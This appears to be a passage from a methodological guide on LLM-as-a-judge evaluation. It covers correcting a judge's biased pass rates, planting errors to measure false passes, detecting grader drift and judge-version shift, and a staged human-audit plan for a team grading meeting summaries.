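Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a correction can fail when it applies a judge's error rates on one model to another. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model, for which labels were available, and used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to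 correct both models' scores.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points |
| Correction with Qwen's labels | −33.0 points |
| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.2 points (interval −63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference with labels for each model | +14.9 points (interval +5.9 to +23.7) |

Under the correction, the judge's many rejections of Gemma's good answers counted as evidence that the answers were bad. The resulting 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, was entirely below zero even though Gemma was actually better. Using separate labels removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. The models were weak and the judge was unusually poor for the task, so most errors will be smaller,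 but reusing labels can make any judge's results worse.

Researchers sometimes reuse error rates on kinds of data where they haven't checked them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and used those error rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two human comments, and the paper says its assumption that the error rates also apply to such pairs is untested.

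Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing the judge's old error rates against 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new model or period. If the corrected scores are too high or too low on average, the team should measure the errors again or not report a level. In their experiment, which used GPT-5's scores in place of human labels, this test caught a deliberately unhelpful model whose quality the judge had overestimated by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale.

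An audit of that size would often miss the difference between 96.5% and 93.5%, which takes roughly 500 random labels to detect reliably. Testing the false-pass rate directly takes far fewer examples. Given 20 bad summaries, a judge with a 10% false-pass rate accepts about 2, and a judge with a 50% rate accepts about 10. But 20 bad summaries are hard to find when the model rarely produces one.

### Planting errors

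Planting errors in good outputs is the quickest way to get bad ones. In a good launch summary, for example, someone might change "17 March" to "27 March", describe the postponed budget as approved, or delete Tom's task. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists similar changes for scientific papers, such as a number that contradicts a table, a claim stronger than the results support, and a reversed trend.

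A test that plants errors should also give the grader the original version, so that a grader that flags everything gets no credit. *EngTrace* (2025) planted one defect in each of 120 engineering solutions and counted it as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original step. Half of the defects changed one digit, and the other half misstated a rule or formula. Four model judges flagged at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors.

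Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the model's own. A team should therefore base them on the kinds of error it has recently found in real outputs, and replace them when those kinds change.

### Signs that a yes/no check is failing

As with GenEval, false fails can keep the highest possible pass rate below 100%. For the judge of the meeting summaries, that ceiling is about 96%. When the judge passes 93% of summaries and 93.5% are actually good, about 37 of its 70 rejections are good summaries, so more than half of the apparent failures are the judge's errors.

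Rising disagreement is another sign that the method should change, but raw agreement can hide it. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms, two native speakers agreed on 94.0% of one Qwen model's outputs and 86.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.82 for Claude, so the raw percentages are weak support for the paper's conclusion that stronger models produce more borderline cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each output, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. The model judge did worse where people disagreed.

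The limits in the last column are rough suggestions, not established thresholds:

| Sign | Test | When to change method |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything passes | Regrade all the rejected outputs | Half or more of them are good |
| Graders disagree more | Two people grade 50 new outputs and 50 old ones | Kappa is clearly lower on the new ones |
| Experts overturn lay verdicts | An expert regrades 50 outputs that laypeople passed | The expert rejects a larger share than the reported failure rate |
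| Planted errors go unnoticed | Mix 20 altered outputs into an ordinary batch | Graders accept more than 5 |

Regrading old outputs helps a team tell whether the graders or the work changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) does this for model judges with a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. If the judge's verdicts on the anchors change, the judge has changed. But a judge can be stable on the anchors and still miss a new model's subtler errors, so the team also needs human labels on new outputs.

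Anchors are particularly useful when a newer model replaces the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges that scored research proposals. Switching to the new version replaced 37–59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Repeated runs of the same version also changed which proposals made the top 30%, but switching versions increased that turnover by 12 to 35 percentage points. One new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each.

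Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 grading calls on anchors before switching to a new judge. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the anchors differently from the old judge, the team should regrade its old outputs or keep the old judge. If all the scores have moved together, adjusting the scale is enough. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing much of the data, though the rule also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of judges.

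### A staged procedure for one team

Suppose a team's product writes 1,000 meeting summaries a month. Someone who attended a meeting needs 3 minutes to say whether its summary is acceptable. Writing down the meeting's decisions and tasks takes 5 minutes, and using those notes to answer six questions about the summary takes another 5. These times are assumptions, and a real team would use its own.

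| Stage | Work for people | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect by eye | Say yes or no to 50 summaries | 2.5 |
| 2. Split the question | Write notes on 100 new meetings, and have two people answer six questions about each summary | 25 |
| 3. Add programs | Write scripts and test them on the 100 labelled summaries | 8 |
| 4. Add a model judge | Label another 100 summaries and plant errors in 40 good ones | 20 |
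| 5. Keep a human audit | Check 200 summaries and plant 20 new errors every month | 35 a month |

In the first stage, the team learns what a bad summary looks like, which is why AI Evals FAQ recommends starting with yes/no labels. This stage is enough while failures are common and obvious. Once most summaries pass, or two colleagues keep disagreeing about why one fails, the team should turn its reasons for rejection into separate questions. Two people then answer those questions for the 100 new summaries to check whether they agree, and the answers they settle on become the trusted labels.

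Scripts should take over only the requirements that the team can specify completely, such as a word limit or a required heading. They check these better than a model judge does. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a general model reviewer found 11 of 27 planted defects in a medical manuscript and its supporting files. The defects it missed included a duplicated reference and placeholder page numbers, which a short program can find every time.

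The team needs a model judge when it has more summaries than people can check. Grading all 1,000 by hand would take 167 hours a month. Before relying on the judge, the team measures both error rates on its 200 labelled summaries and 40 altered ones. If the judge accepts only 4 of the 40, its true false-pass rate on errors of that kind could still be anywhere from 4% to 23%. The test can therefore rule out a bad judge, but it is too small to show that a judge is very good.

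For the monthly audit, people check all 70 summaries that the judge rejected and a random 130 of the 930 it accepted. Weighting the results by the size of each group estimates the month's true pass rate to within about 3 percentage points, slightly better than 200 random checks would. Both the judge and the people also check the 20 planted errors, since either may have started to miss the kinds of errors the current model makes. If the judge accepts more than 5 of them, the team should stop reporting the judge's pass rate and report the estimate from the people's checks until a revised question or a better judge catches those errors.
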